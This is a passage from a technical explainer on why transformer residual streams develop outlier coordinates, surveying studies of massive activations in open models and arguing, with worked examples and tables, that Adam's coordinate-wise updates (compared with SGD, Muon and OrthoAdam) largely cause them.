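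The Pythia models suit this question because EleutherAI released checkpoints from throughout training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activations to the median across several Pythia sizes. The largest activations developed during training, along a curve that a five-parameter formula fits well. The paper argues that one could therefore predict outliers from a model's design before training it. But five parameters can fit many smooth curves, so the fit alone is weak evidence about the cause.

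A model's largest activation can keep growing late in training. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkpoints of Ling-mini. Its largest activation rose from 7,648 at 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 at 20 trillion, an increase of 34 per cent.

### Current open models

The Ling-mini checkpoints were part of a larger survey, in which Chen and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 checkpoints from eight model families, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. They tested for "massive activations", which are values greater than 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median of the same token's vector. A massive activation may occur on only one token, so its coordinate is not necessarily an outlier coordinate, which is large across many inputs. It still shows that the vector is not randomly oriented.

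Twenty of the 24 checkpoints passed. The true number may be lower, because the values listed for two of them give ratios below 1,000 (59 for Gemma 2 2B and 742 for Qwen3.5-27B). But a ratio of 1,000 is far stricter than necessary for detecting privileged axes, because the largest of several trillion Gaussian values would be only about 10 times the median. The four checkpoints that failed had ratios between about 55 and 574, so three of them probably have privileged coordinates too. The fourth, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is less clear because its peak came after the final normalization, where uneven gains could have produced it.

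Within a family, larger models usually have larger peak activations. The maximum rises from 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 30,848 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 245,760 in Gemma 3 4B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same trend in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, however, the 9B model has a lower peak than the 2B model.

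Across families, model size predicts little about the peak value. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its weights for each token), peaks at 132, less than a five-thousandth of the maximum in Gemma 3 27B. Much of this variation comes from differences in the overall scale of each model's vectors. Among the 20 checkpoints that passed, 17 have peaks between about 1,100 and 7,800 times the median of the same vector, while the ratio for Gemma 3 27B is about 22,000.

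A low maximum can therefore be misleading. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, in line with the later survey, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. A value of 30 is still a strong outlier if most coordinates are near 1, as in the worked example. But in models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, whereas models without them needed hundreds of directions.

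### A few axes or the whole basis?

High kurtosis can come from a few large coordinates, so it does not show that every coordinate has its own meaning. If k equally large coordinates dominate a vector of width d, its kurtosis is about d/k, so dividing d by the kurtosis gives a rough count of the dominant coordinates. (Researchers compute a similar quantity, the participation ratio, for singular vectors.) For the largest model of Kaul and colleagues, this count is about 1 for the first token and 6 for later ones. In the middle layers of their models, the largest coordinate accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. The 20 to 60 coordinates that Elhage and colleagues counted are 2 to 5 per cent of the model's width.

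If only a few axes are special, the remaining dimensions should have an arbitrary orientation that differs between training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares such runs for a two-layer toy transformer of width 64, which tracks nested brackets, and for nine versions of Pythia-70m, which has a width of 512. For each pair of models, the paper feeds the same text to both and finds the rotation R that maps one set of activations onto the other with the smallest squared error. It then checks in several ways whether R looks like a uniformly random rotation:

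- **Distance from the identity.** The squared distance between R and I is 2d − 2·tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation tr(R) is close to 0, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia. The average was 31.99. In the toy models with independent starting weights, it was within 5 per cent of the expected 11.31.
- **Eigenvalues.** The eigenvalues of a rotation are complex numbers on a circle of radius 1, and a random rotation spreads them almost evenly. A statistical test found no difference between the fitted rotations and simulated random ones.
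- **Distance from a permutation.** If two models had the same features on their axes in a different order, R would be a permutation matrix, which only reorders coordinates. For Pythia, the nearest permutation was 29.6 away, about as far as one would expect for a random rotation.

Only the permutation check gives much evidence about privileged axes. A random reordering of 512 coordinates is also at a distance of about 32 from the identity, with eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the circle. Two models in which every axis was privileged could therefore have given similar distance and eigenvalue results. The permutation result makes it very unlikely that the Pythia models share a full set of features aligned with the axes.

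Two models can have a few outlier coordinates even if the rotation R fitted between them looks random. If six coordinates in one model matched six in the other exactly, and the rest of R were random, the distance from R to the nearest permutation would fall by less than 0.2. The paper also subtracts the mean of each coordinate before fitting R, which removes any outlier whose value is nearly constant across tokens. The Pythia family appears to have both outlier coordinates and random rotations between runs.

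The uniformly random appearance of R is also weaker evidence than it seems. Activations determine R well only in directions where they vary substantially, and noise determines the rest. Fitting R to two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise would also produce a uniformly random rotation. It is stronger evidence that sparse autoencoders transfer successfully between models. In the toy model, however, the autoencoder also reconstructed 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show little more than that the covariances match.

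Comparing when individual features are active is a stricter test. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation between the same feature's activity in two models from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Much of the difference between the models remains, and according to the paper, part of it is not a rotation.

The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers only small models. All the fitted Pythia rotations use the same model as their reference, so they are not independent of one another. Testing models above 10 billion parameters is left to future work, and outliers tend to be stronger and more systematic in larger models. A more direct test would be to remove the outlier coordinates from a single model and measure the kurtosis of the rest. If it stayed well above 3, more of the basis would be privileged than the outliers alone suggest.

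## Why Adam's updates depend on the coordinate axes

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so its updates depend on the coordinate axes. Plain gradient descent does not do this division, and rotating its starting weights rotates its whole training path with them. Adam can therefore treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions in every training run, even when the architecture and starting weights treat all directions alike.

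### The two update rules

Put all of a model's weights into one long vector w. The gradient g lists the derivative of the loss f with respect to each weight. Gradient descent takes a step against the gradient, with a size set by the learning rate η:

w ← w − ηg

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the same rule with g estimated from a random batch of data. Adam instead keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its squared entries. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, write the rule as follows, apart from weight decay:

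m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The square, the square root and the division act on each entry separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages; in the paper's GPT-2 runs, they are 0.9 and 0.95. Both averages, m and v, start at zero, and m̂ and v̂ correct for this. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

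The division largely cancels the size of the gradient. A weight whose gradient is always 100 and a weight whose gradient is always 0.01 both move by η at each step. Under gradient descent, the first would move 10,000 times as far as the second.

### Equivariance

Let R be a rotation of the whole weight vector, and define the rotated loss f_R(w) = f(Rᵀw), so that f_R(Rw) = f(w). Zhang and colleagues call an optimizer rotation-equivariant if, whenever it moves from w₀ to w₁, w₂, … on f, it moves from Rw₀ to Rw₁, Rw₂, … on f_R.

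The proof for gradient descent takes two lines. By the chain rule, the gradient of f_R at Rw is R∇f(RᵀRw) = Rg. One step from Rw therefore gives

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

which is the original result rotated by R. The same holds at every later step, so the whole path rotates. Momentum, which replaces g by a weighted sum of past gradients, does not change this, because every gradient in the sum rotates by the same R.

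Some rotations, such as the joint rotation of the residual stream's matrices, preserve the model's function. They leave the loss unchanged, so f_R = f. Two models that differ only by such a rotation stay rotated copies of each other throughout training if the optimizer is equivariant and both are trained on the same data.

### Why Adam is not equivariant

Rotating the gradients rotates Adam's average m in the same way, because m is a weighted sum of gradients, but it does not rotate v, which averages their squared entries. For example, the gradient (1, 0) has squared entries (1, 0). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose squared entries are (0.5, 0.5), whereas rotating the squared entries gives (0.71, 0.71). The order of squaring and rotating changes the result, so no rotation of v can make the two runs match.

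Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring the coordinates commutes with reordering them and removes any sign flips. Adam is therefore equivariant under signed permutations, the rotations and reflections that only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Only eight of the infinitely many rotations and reflections in two dimensions, including the identity, are signed permutations.

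### The sign update

Setting β₁, β₂ and ε to zero reduces Adam to a very simple rule. Each entry of g is divided by its own absolute value, which leaves only its sign:

w ← w − η sign(g)

Adam's first step follows this rule almost exactly, because at that point m̂ = g and v̂ = g². The table compares the rule with gradient descent for gradients of length 1 at different angles to the first axis, with η = 1 and the minus sign left out.

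| Angle of gradient | Gradient descent step | Sign step | Length of sign step | Angle of sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 45° |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 45° |

Under the sign update, a gradient along an axis gives a step of length 1, and the same gradient turned by 45 degrees gives a step of length √2. In d dimensions, the length ranges from 1 to √d, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. The update can also change the direction, turning a gradient at 20 degrees to an axis into a step at 45 degrees.

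This proves that the update depends on the axes, but it does not explain why activations become concentrated on a few of them, and could even suggest that they would spread out. To first order, a sign step lowers the loss by η times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is 1 for the gradient on the axis and 1.41 for the diagonal one. The step also moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, however small that gradient is.

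Real Adam averages over time, so the sign update is only an approximation. If a coordinate's gradient is pure noise, its positive and negative values partly cancel in m but not in v. With β₁ = 0.9 and independent noise at each step, a typical step for that coordinate is about 0.23η instead of η. In the transformer experiments in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023), sign descent closes most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam when each gradient uses the full training set, but it can do worse than SGD with small batches. The approximation is therefore best when gradients have little noise. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) concludes that Adam may be closer to sign descent than to natural gradient descent, a method that corrects for the geometry of the model's predictions.

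### Orientation from the seed or from the axes

If neither the starting weights nor the loss favours the coordinate axes, an equivariant optimizer cannot favour them on average. Gaussian starting weights w₀ are as likely as their rotated version Rw₀. If R preserves the function and training from w₀ ends at w, training from Rw₀ ends at Rw. Each trained model is therefore as likely as any rotated copy of it, so across many random seeds, training favours no direction in the residual stream. This argument requires an architecture without per-coordinate gains or dropout on the stream.

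A single run can still have strongly preferred directions. Training may make the residual stream very large in some direction because that helps the model fit the data, but the random starting weights determine which direction. The chance that it lies close to an axis is negligible, so the large activation would spread over many coordinates instead of producing an outlier coordinate.

With Adam, the argument holds for signed permutations but fails for other rotations. The axes are the same in every run, so if Adam favours them over other directions, it does so whatever the seed. But Adam treats all the axes alike, and which ones end up with outliers is a matter of chance. An optimizer such as Adam could explain why the outlier in LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices lies on an axis, but not why it is coordinate 2533 rather than another.

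### A test for other optimizers

Singh gives an exact description of the equivariant rules that use only the current gradient. The analysis starts with a model whose loss depends on two matrices A and B only through their product ABᵀ. Replacing A by AQ and B by BQ, where Q is orthogonal, leaves the product unchanged and turns the gradient G of each factor into GQ. An update rule Φ respects this symmetry if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q. Singh's theorem, which adapts an earlier result about equivariant functions, states that this is true for every Q if and only if

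Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. One direction is easy to check. Since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, H does not change, and the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ. For the other direction, think of the rows of G as vectors. GGᵀ contains all the dot products between them, and these are the only facts about the rows that do not depend on the axes. An equivariant rule can therefore only add up the rows of G, with coefficients that depend on those dot products.

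No rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry has this form, so the sign update doesn't have it. The same algebra applies to the residual stream, where a rotation also multiplies the gradient of a reading matrix on the right. For a writing matrix, the rotation multiplies the gradient on the left, so the theorem applies to the gradient's transpose.

Many optimizers take the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but they measure size with different norms. Singh's theorem leads to a simpler test for these optimizers. Such an optimizer is equivariant if multiplying a matrix on the right by a rotation never changes the matrix's norm.

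| Rule | Update for G = UΣVᵀ | H | Norm | Does rotation preserve the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | G | I | Square root of the sum of squared entries | Yes |
| Muon, without momentum | UVᵀ | (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) | Largest singular value | Yes |
| Sign descent | sign(G) | None | Largest absolute entry | No |

Adam's updates depend on the coordinate axes because Adam corresponds to the largest-entry norm, which rotation can change. For example, the row (1, 0) has a largest entry of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation its largest entry is about 0.71. Muon, a newer optimizer, sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to 1. Its updates don't depend on the axes, because rotation leaves singular values unchanged.

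A transformer trained with Muon can still have preferred axes. Zhang and colleagues note that Muon's developers recommend it only for the matrices of internal layers, and recommend a rule such as AdamW (Adam with a separate form of weight decay) for the embedding, the unembedding and vectors such as normalization gains. The embedding writes to the residual stream and the unembedding reads from it, so some of the updates depend on the stream's axes.

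### Sorting nine optimizers

Singh then tested whether equivariance makes a practical difference, using a problem with infinitely many perfect solutions. The task is to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (one with only three nonzero singular values) from fewer than 500 random linear measurements. The model is again a product of two matrices, and its weights start close to zero. The recovery error is the size of the difference between the learned and hidden matrices, divided by the size of the hidden matrix.

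Four of the nine optimizers are equivariant:

- gradient descent
- scalar-Adam, which divides all entries by a single shared number
- Muon
- Shampoo, which rescales the gradient with matrices built from its whole history

Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor all apply nonlinear operations to individual coordinates. Singh ran each optimizer with three seeds, at the learning rate that gave it the best recovery. The worst equivariant run had a lower error (0.313) than the best coordinate-wise run (0.337). Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a 100-fold range of learning rates.

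The two groups do not overlap, but the gap between them is small and does not persist in every setting. Shampoo with a fixed damping constant did worse than Adam on four of five problem sizes, the largest of which was 256. Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. An equivariant optimizer that Singh designed as a counterexample had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. Equivariance guarantees that functionally identical starting points lead to functionally identical results, but those results can still be poor. Their quality also depends on how quickly the optimizer increases small singular values relative to large ones.

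Singh also tried to separate the broken symmetry from Adam's other effects. Scalar-Adam had an error of 0.201, compared with 0.570 for Adam. Singh then tested "row pooling", in which all the entries in a row share one value of v. This version is equivariant because rotation mixes entries within a row but preserves the row's length. Different rows can still have different step sizes. Row pooling had an error of 0.461, which closes about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and Scalar-Adam. Singh attributes this share to the broken symmetry and the rest to the unequal step sizes between rows. The split is approximate, because pooling also removes the differences in step size within each row, which could themselves affect recovery.

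Smaller steps do not make Adam's solution converge to gradient descent's. Singh filled in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel, and compared the fitted matrices at equal training loss. As the learning rate shrank, Adam's distance from gradient descent levelled off at roughly 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different learning rates. Scalar-Adam's distance from gradient descent came within a factor of 15 of that baseline.

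### Twins that start as the same function

Two sets of weights that compute the same function can compute different functions after one sign update. Suppose a query vector and a key vector are both (1, 0), and the loss is their dot product, which is 1. The gradient for each vector is then the other vector. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sign update changes both vectors to (0.9, 0), and their product falls to 0.81. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees before training gives (0.71, 0.71) and leaves their product at 1, but the sign update then subtracts 0.1 from every entry, and the product falls to 0.74. Gradient descent gives 0.81 in both cases.

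Singh ran this comparison in a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer, trained to add numbers modulo 47. One network was a copy of the other with a random rotation applied to the query and key matrices of each head. The rotation left all the attention scores unchanged, so both networks initially computed the same function. They then trained on the same data in the same order. As a baseline, Singh trained other pairs that differed only by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷, to measure how much tiny numerical differences alone would make two networks diverge.

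After one step with Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the twins' products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 per cent, relative to their size. Rotating a head does not change this product, so the twins had learned different attention patterns. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close as the perturbed pair. With Muon, both pairs drifted apart by the same amount later in training, which suggests that numerical error was the cause.

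Singh found the same early split in LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model to fine-tune it. The twins' losses on new data stayed close there, so a different solution is not necessarily worse.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its experiments use small models, although Singh confirmed the attention split at the width of GPT-2 small. The rotations act inside attention heads and adapters, so they show that Adam depends on the axes of those spaces. The theory implies that Adam also depends on the axes of the residual stream, but the twin experiment did not test that directly.

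### Rotating the space in which Adam works

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether the standard axes help Adam to train faster. They kept the network and its weights as they were, and rotated only the gradients that Adam uses:

1. Compute the gradient g in the usual way.
2. Rotate it to Rg.
3. Let Adam update m and v from Rg and calculate a step.
4. Rotate the step back with Rᵀ and apply it to the weights.

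With SGD, the two rotations cancel, and the training curves with and without rotation were identical. A full rotation matrix for GPT-2's 124 million parameters would have over 10¹⁶ entries, so the researchers shuffled the weights into groups of 768 and rotated every group by the same random matrix. The effect of rotation on Adam levelled off at group sizes well below 768.

They varied which weights the rotation could mix:

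| Rotation | Weights that it mixes | Effect on Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All weights in the network | 16% slower for GPT-2, 96% slower for a vision transformer |
| Layer-wise | Weights in the same layer | Slower, but less so than global |
| Input-wise | Weights that leave the same input neuron | Slower, but less so than layer-wise |
| Output-wise | Weights that lead to the same output neuron | No slowdown, and a slight improvement for GPT-2 |

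The vision transformer had 22 million parameters. None of the rotations had much effect on ResNet-50, an image model without attention. The large experiments took too much compute to repeat with several seeds, so small differences such as the slight improvement for GPT-2 could be chance. Trying other values of β₂ did not close the gap between standard and globally rotated training.

Unlike function-preserving rotations, these random global rotations mix weights from unrelated parts of the network, so the loss has a different orientation relative to the axes along which Adam scales its steps. If R preserved the function, the four steps above would be equivalent to ordinary Adam training from the starting weights Rw₀. With Gaussian starting weights and no per-coordinate gains, Rw₀ is as likely as w₀, so there would be no slowdown on average. The 16 and 96 per cent figures therefore show that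 Adam benefits from the axes of weight space in general, but not that it benefits from the axes of the residual stream.

The output-wise result suggests that Adam may hardly benefit from scaling its steps separately for each stream coordinate. In a matrix that reads from the stream, the weights leading to one output neuron form a row, with one entry for each coordinate. An output-wise rotation mixes these entries, so Adam can no longer do this, yet training was no slower. Similarly, rotating the embedding matrix only within each token's vector had no noticeable effect, although rotating the whole matrix together hurt training more than rotating any other type of layer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from token frequency, since common and rare tokens receive very different gradients. Rotating value matrices, however, did noticeable harm even when the rotation was output-wise.

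Adam's speed thus seems to depend more on separate step sizes for different tokens and neurons than for different stream coordinates. If so, any preference for the stream's axes may be a side effect that contributes little to training.

Adam can train a model faster on rotated axes than on the standard ones. Zhang and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 by computing the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ of each layer's gradient every 250 steps and running Adam on UᵀGV. Without averaging, this method gives the same update as Muon immediately after each decomposition. At that point UᵀGV equals the diagonal matrix Σ, so Adam divides each nonzero entry by itself, leaving ones on the diagonal, and rotating back gives Muon's update, UVᵀ.

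These axes are computed from the gradient, so they rotate with it. If a function-preserving rotation changes G to GQ, V changes to QᵀV, and UᵀGV stays the same. The version of Adam that performed best in the study therefore does not depend on the coordinate axes in which these matrices are stored.

### Why the standard axes may suit Adam

The curvature of the loss may explain why the standard axes work better than random ones. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvectors include the directions in which the loss curves most and least. Gradient descent is slow when curvatures differ greatly, because the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all the others. Scaling each coordinate separately can fix this, but only if the high-curvature directions lie close to the axes. The following example has curvatures of 100 and 1.

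| | Eigenvectors on the axes | Eigenvectors at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the Hessian | (100, 0) and (0, 1) | (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5) |
| Ratio of largest to smallest curvature | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest ratio after rescaling the coordinates | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of absolute entries | 101 | 200 |

In the first case, dividing the coordinates by suitable numbers makes the two curvatures equal. In the second, the two coordinates look alike, so rescaling them does not help. Adam scales by gradient size, not curvature, but coordinates with high curvature often have large gradients, so the effect can be similar.

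*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that the convergence of sign descent depends on a smoothness constant that gets worse as the eigenvectors turn away from the axes. In this example, the constant equals the sum of the absolute entries, shown in the last row of the table. The corresponding constant for gradient descent is 100 in both cases. An earlier paper, *Dissecting Adam* (2017), had similarly concluded that the sign update should do well on noisy problems with very uneven curvature if they are close to axis-aligned. It did not establish whether real problems have these properties.

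Sareen and colleagues found that the Hessian eigenvectors of trained networks are more aligned with the coordinate axes than random directions are. This is some evidence of partial alignment, but it was measured after training, so the alignment could partly result from the path the optimizer took. Being more aligned than random directions is also a weak condition in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions.

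Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by estimating the sum of the absolute Hessian entries for GPT-2. The sum rose under global rotation and fell with the axes from the singular value decomposition, in line with Adam's performance, but it did not match the results for output-wise rotations. They also found that the largest Hessian entries link weights that lead to the same output neuron. Output-wise rotations preserve this block structure, while global rotations destroy it, which fits the pattern of slowdowns. But the blocks alone do not describe the curvature well, because the small entries outside them are so numerous that together they account for most of the change in the gradient when the weights move.

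Adam's performance correlated most closely with how nearly equal the singular values of each layer's update were. They were closest to equal with the axes from the singular value decomposition and furthest from equal under global rotation, with the standard axes and output-wise rotations in between. The comparison covers a handful of rotation types, and Zhang and colleagues do not have a theory of why more equal singular values should speed up training.

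## Experiments that trace outlier coordinates to the optimizer

When researchers train a transformer with an optimizer that does not depend on the coordinate axes, outlier coordinates usually shrink or disappear, and the model can still reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam helps cause them, but it is not the only cause. A model can keep most of its outliers when Adam trains only the embeddings and another optimizer trains the internal matrices. Researchers only partly understand how axis-dependent updates produce a few huge coordinates.

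### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues traced the outliers to Adam by ruling out other causes in a 200-million-parameter model with a width of 1,280. They started with LayerNorm, the one notable operation on the residual stream that depends on its axes. They trained a version of the model with RMSNorm and a single gain for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its activations had equally heavy or slightly heavier tails. Outliers therefore do not require mean subtraction or per-coordinate gains, although such gains can still make them worse.

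Rounding error was the next possible cause. Computers store each number with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can erase the small one. In the 16-bit format float16, for example, 2,048 + 0.5 rounds back to 2,048. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models keep large and small features on separate coordinates because this reduces such errors. Rotating the finished model, which mixes large and small values on every coordinate, barely changed its loss, so rounding is not a problem when the model runs. It could still matter during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude.

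To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. With a rotation R, a layer reads Rx instead of x and multiplies its output by Rᵀ before adding it to the stream. The "shared rotation" model uses the same R everywhere, while the "independent rotations" model uses a different one for every read and write.

| Model | Kurtosis of the stream | Kurtosis in the frame where layers compute |
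|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | the same, since the frames coincide |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

A little algebra explains the shared-rotation result. Let y = Rx be the vector that the layers read. When a layer writes x ← x + RᵀWh, multiplying both sides by R gives

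y ← y + Wh

This model differs from an ordinary transformer with y as its stream only in that it accumulates and rounds the running sum along the axes of x. Adam updates its weights as usual. If rounding in that sum caused outliers, they would lie on the axes of x, but they lay on the axes of y, which are the axes of the stored weights.

With independent rotations, the layers no longer share any axes. Suppose training leads one layer to write a large value on coordinate 5 of its own frame. In another layer's frame, that value is spread over all 1,280 coordinates, at about 1/36 of its original size on each. With a shared frame, the value is on coordinate 5 for every layer, and every layer can add to it there. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a single layer has only a small effect and that large outliers emerge when all the layers use the same axes.

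The models' losses differed slightly during the first billion tokens, then matched to within noise. The model with independent rotations had almost no outliers in any frame, so outliers are not necessary for good performance. Elhage and colleagues also take this result as evidence against the rounding hypothesis, because a model that needed special axes to limit rounding errors should perform worse when its layers use unrelated axes.

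The researchers attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally. It was the strongest axis-dependent operation left on their list, but the list could have been incomplete. The rotations separate the axes of the residual stream from those of the weights, but they can't distinguish Adam's effect from that of any other operation that works along the weights' axes, such as rounding the weights.

### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

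In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer twice on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose to more than 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0, the value for a Gaussian, with SGD.

SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Outliers normally grow during training, so the extra steps should have given them more opportunity to appear. The two models also ended with the same loss, so it is unlikely that the SGD model lacked outliers because it had learned less. The result comes from one very small model and one narrow dataset, although Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive.

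Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters. These models had no biases, a single normalization gain, and "softmax-1", a modified attention formula that lets a head give little attention to every token. They trained most of the models for 40,000 steps, but the SGD models for eight times as long.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
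|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

SGD without momentum produced a much worse model, so its low kurtosis is weak evidence on its own. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam because it trained longer, and it still had almost no outliers.

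Kaul and colleagues attribute outliers to both of Adam's running averages, m (of the gradient) and v (of the squared gradient), but the table suggests that dividing by √v is the main cause. RMSProp, which divides by √v without averaging the gradient, has a kurtosis of 70, compared with only 5 for SGD with momentum, which uses only m. Averaging the gradient as well as dividing by √v doubles the effect. The larger role of v agrees with the theory, since momentum rotates with the gradients and v does not.

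The kurtosis of 5.0 is still a little too high to be chance. If nothing favoured the axes, it would be within a few tenths of 3 at this width. Some other part of training may also have a small effect.

SGD differs from Adam in more than how it treats the axes. It uses one learning rate for the whole network, so weights with small gradients, such as those for rare tokens, change much more slowly than they do with Adam. In principle, this difference could prevent outliers even if the axes were irrelevant. A cleaner test would keep Adam and change only the axes it works along.

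### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to do this. Before training, it draws a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q for each of the model's parameter arrays. At each step, it rotates the gradient by Q, computes Adam's update from the result, and rotates that update back, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of training speed. Suppose there are two weights and Q rotates by 45 degrees. On the first step, Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries. A gradient of (1, 0) rotates to (0.71, 0.71), Adam turns it into (1, 1), and rotating back gives (1.41, 0). A gradient of (0.71, 0.71) rotates to (0, 1), Adam doesn't change it, and rotating back gives (0.71, 0.71). OrthoAdam's steps therefore have lengths 1.41 and 1, while ordinary Adam's would have lengths 1 and 1.41.

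OrthoAdam therefore still has special axes, but they are random and differ from one weight matrix to the next, as in the model with independent rotations. Unlike that model, OrthoAdam keeps the weights and the stream in their standard axes and uses other axes only for Adam's running averages. Any rounding of the stored weights therefore still happens along the standard axes. Kurtosis nevertheless fell from 140 to 3.0, so rounding is very unlikely to cause the outliers.

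Kaul and colleagues also tested OrthoAdam in longer runs, with and without softmax-1. The table gives the kurtosis of all tokens after the first.

| Model | Adam | Adam, softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60 million | 77.9 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 style, 130 million | 141.5 | 144.2 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2 style, 130 million | 170.0 | 181.2 | 169.5 | 6.9 |
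| GPT-2 style, 350 million | 161.8 | not tested | not tested | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4 billion | 351.9 | not tested | not tested | 3.0 |

In the two small GPT-2-style models, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers on later tokens but only a small part of those on the first token. First-token kurtosis fell from 515 to 446 in the 130-million-parameter model. In the Llama-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone had no effect. Both changes together worked in every model.

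The 40,000-step runs show the same dependence on the architecture. Models trained with OrthoAdam had a kurtosis of 323 with the standard softmax. With softmax-1 and per-coordinate RMSNorm gains, kurtosis was 381 for OrthoAdam and 230 for Adam. With LayerNorm, it was 188 for OrthoAdam and 245 for Adam.

The effect of the gains is understandable, because they act on individual stream coordinates regardless of the optimizer. The effect of the softmax is harder to explain, because it acts on attention scores, which do not change when the stream rotates. The softmax can affect how large the stream becomes in some direction, but it does not make that direction more likely to align with a coordinate axis.

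OrthoAdam should not favor any axis of the residual stream, at least if Q is a uniformly random rotation of all the entries in a matrix. If a function-preserving rotation S is applied to the starting weights, replacing Q with QSᵀ rotates the whole training path by S. Since QSᵀ is as likely as Q, no stream axis would be special on average, and kurtosis would be close to 3 with either softmax.

A kurtosis of 323 means that something still distinguished the axes, possibly the rotations themselves. A full Q for a single 768 × 768 weight matrix would have about 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries, so the implementation presumably mixes far fewer weights at a time and may not mix all the stream's coordinates thoroughly.

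OrthoAdam also slightly raised perplexity in the smaller models, although the paper claims "no performance penalty." At 60 million parameters, perplexity rose from 31.9 to 32.4 with the standard softmax and from 31.6 to 31.8 with softmax-1. At 130 million, the increases were 0.2 and 0.1. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that rotating Adam's axes slowed training. For the two largest models, Kaul and colleagues compared only the complete recipe with the standard one, and the complete recipe was slightly better.

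In the 40,000-step runs, OrthoAdam reduced the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. Spreading the stream vector over more coordinates could explain this reduction without the vector becoming shorter. If a rotation spread a value of 432 over 768 coordinates, each would typically have a magnitude of about 16, and the largest would be around 50.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest first-token activation fell from 56,798 to 182. Spreading a vector of the same length across its coordinates would have left a maximum of more than 4,000, so the vector must also have become much shorter. Softmax-1 probably contributed, since on its own it reduced the largest first-token activation in the 130-million-parameter model from 7,018 to 1,134.

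### Making Adam less adaptive

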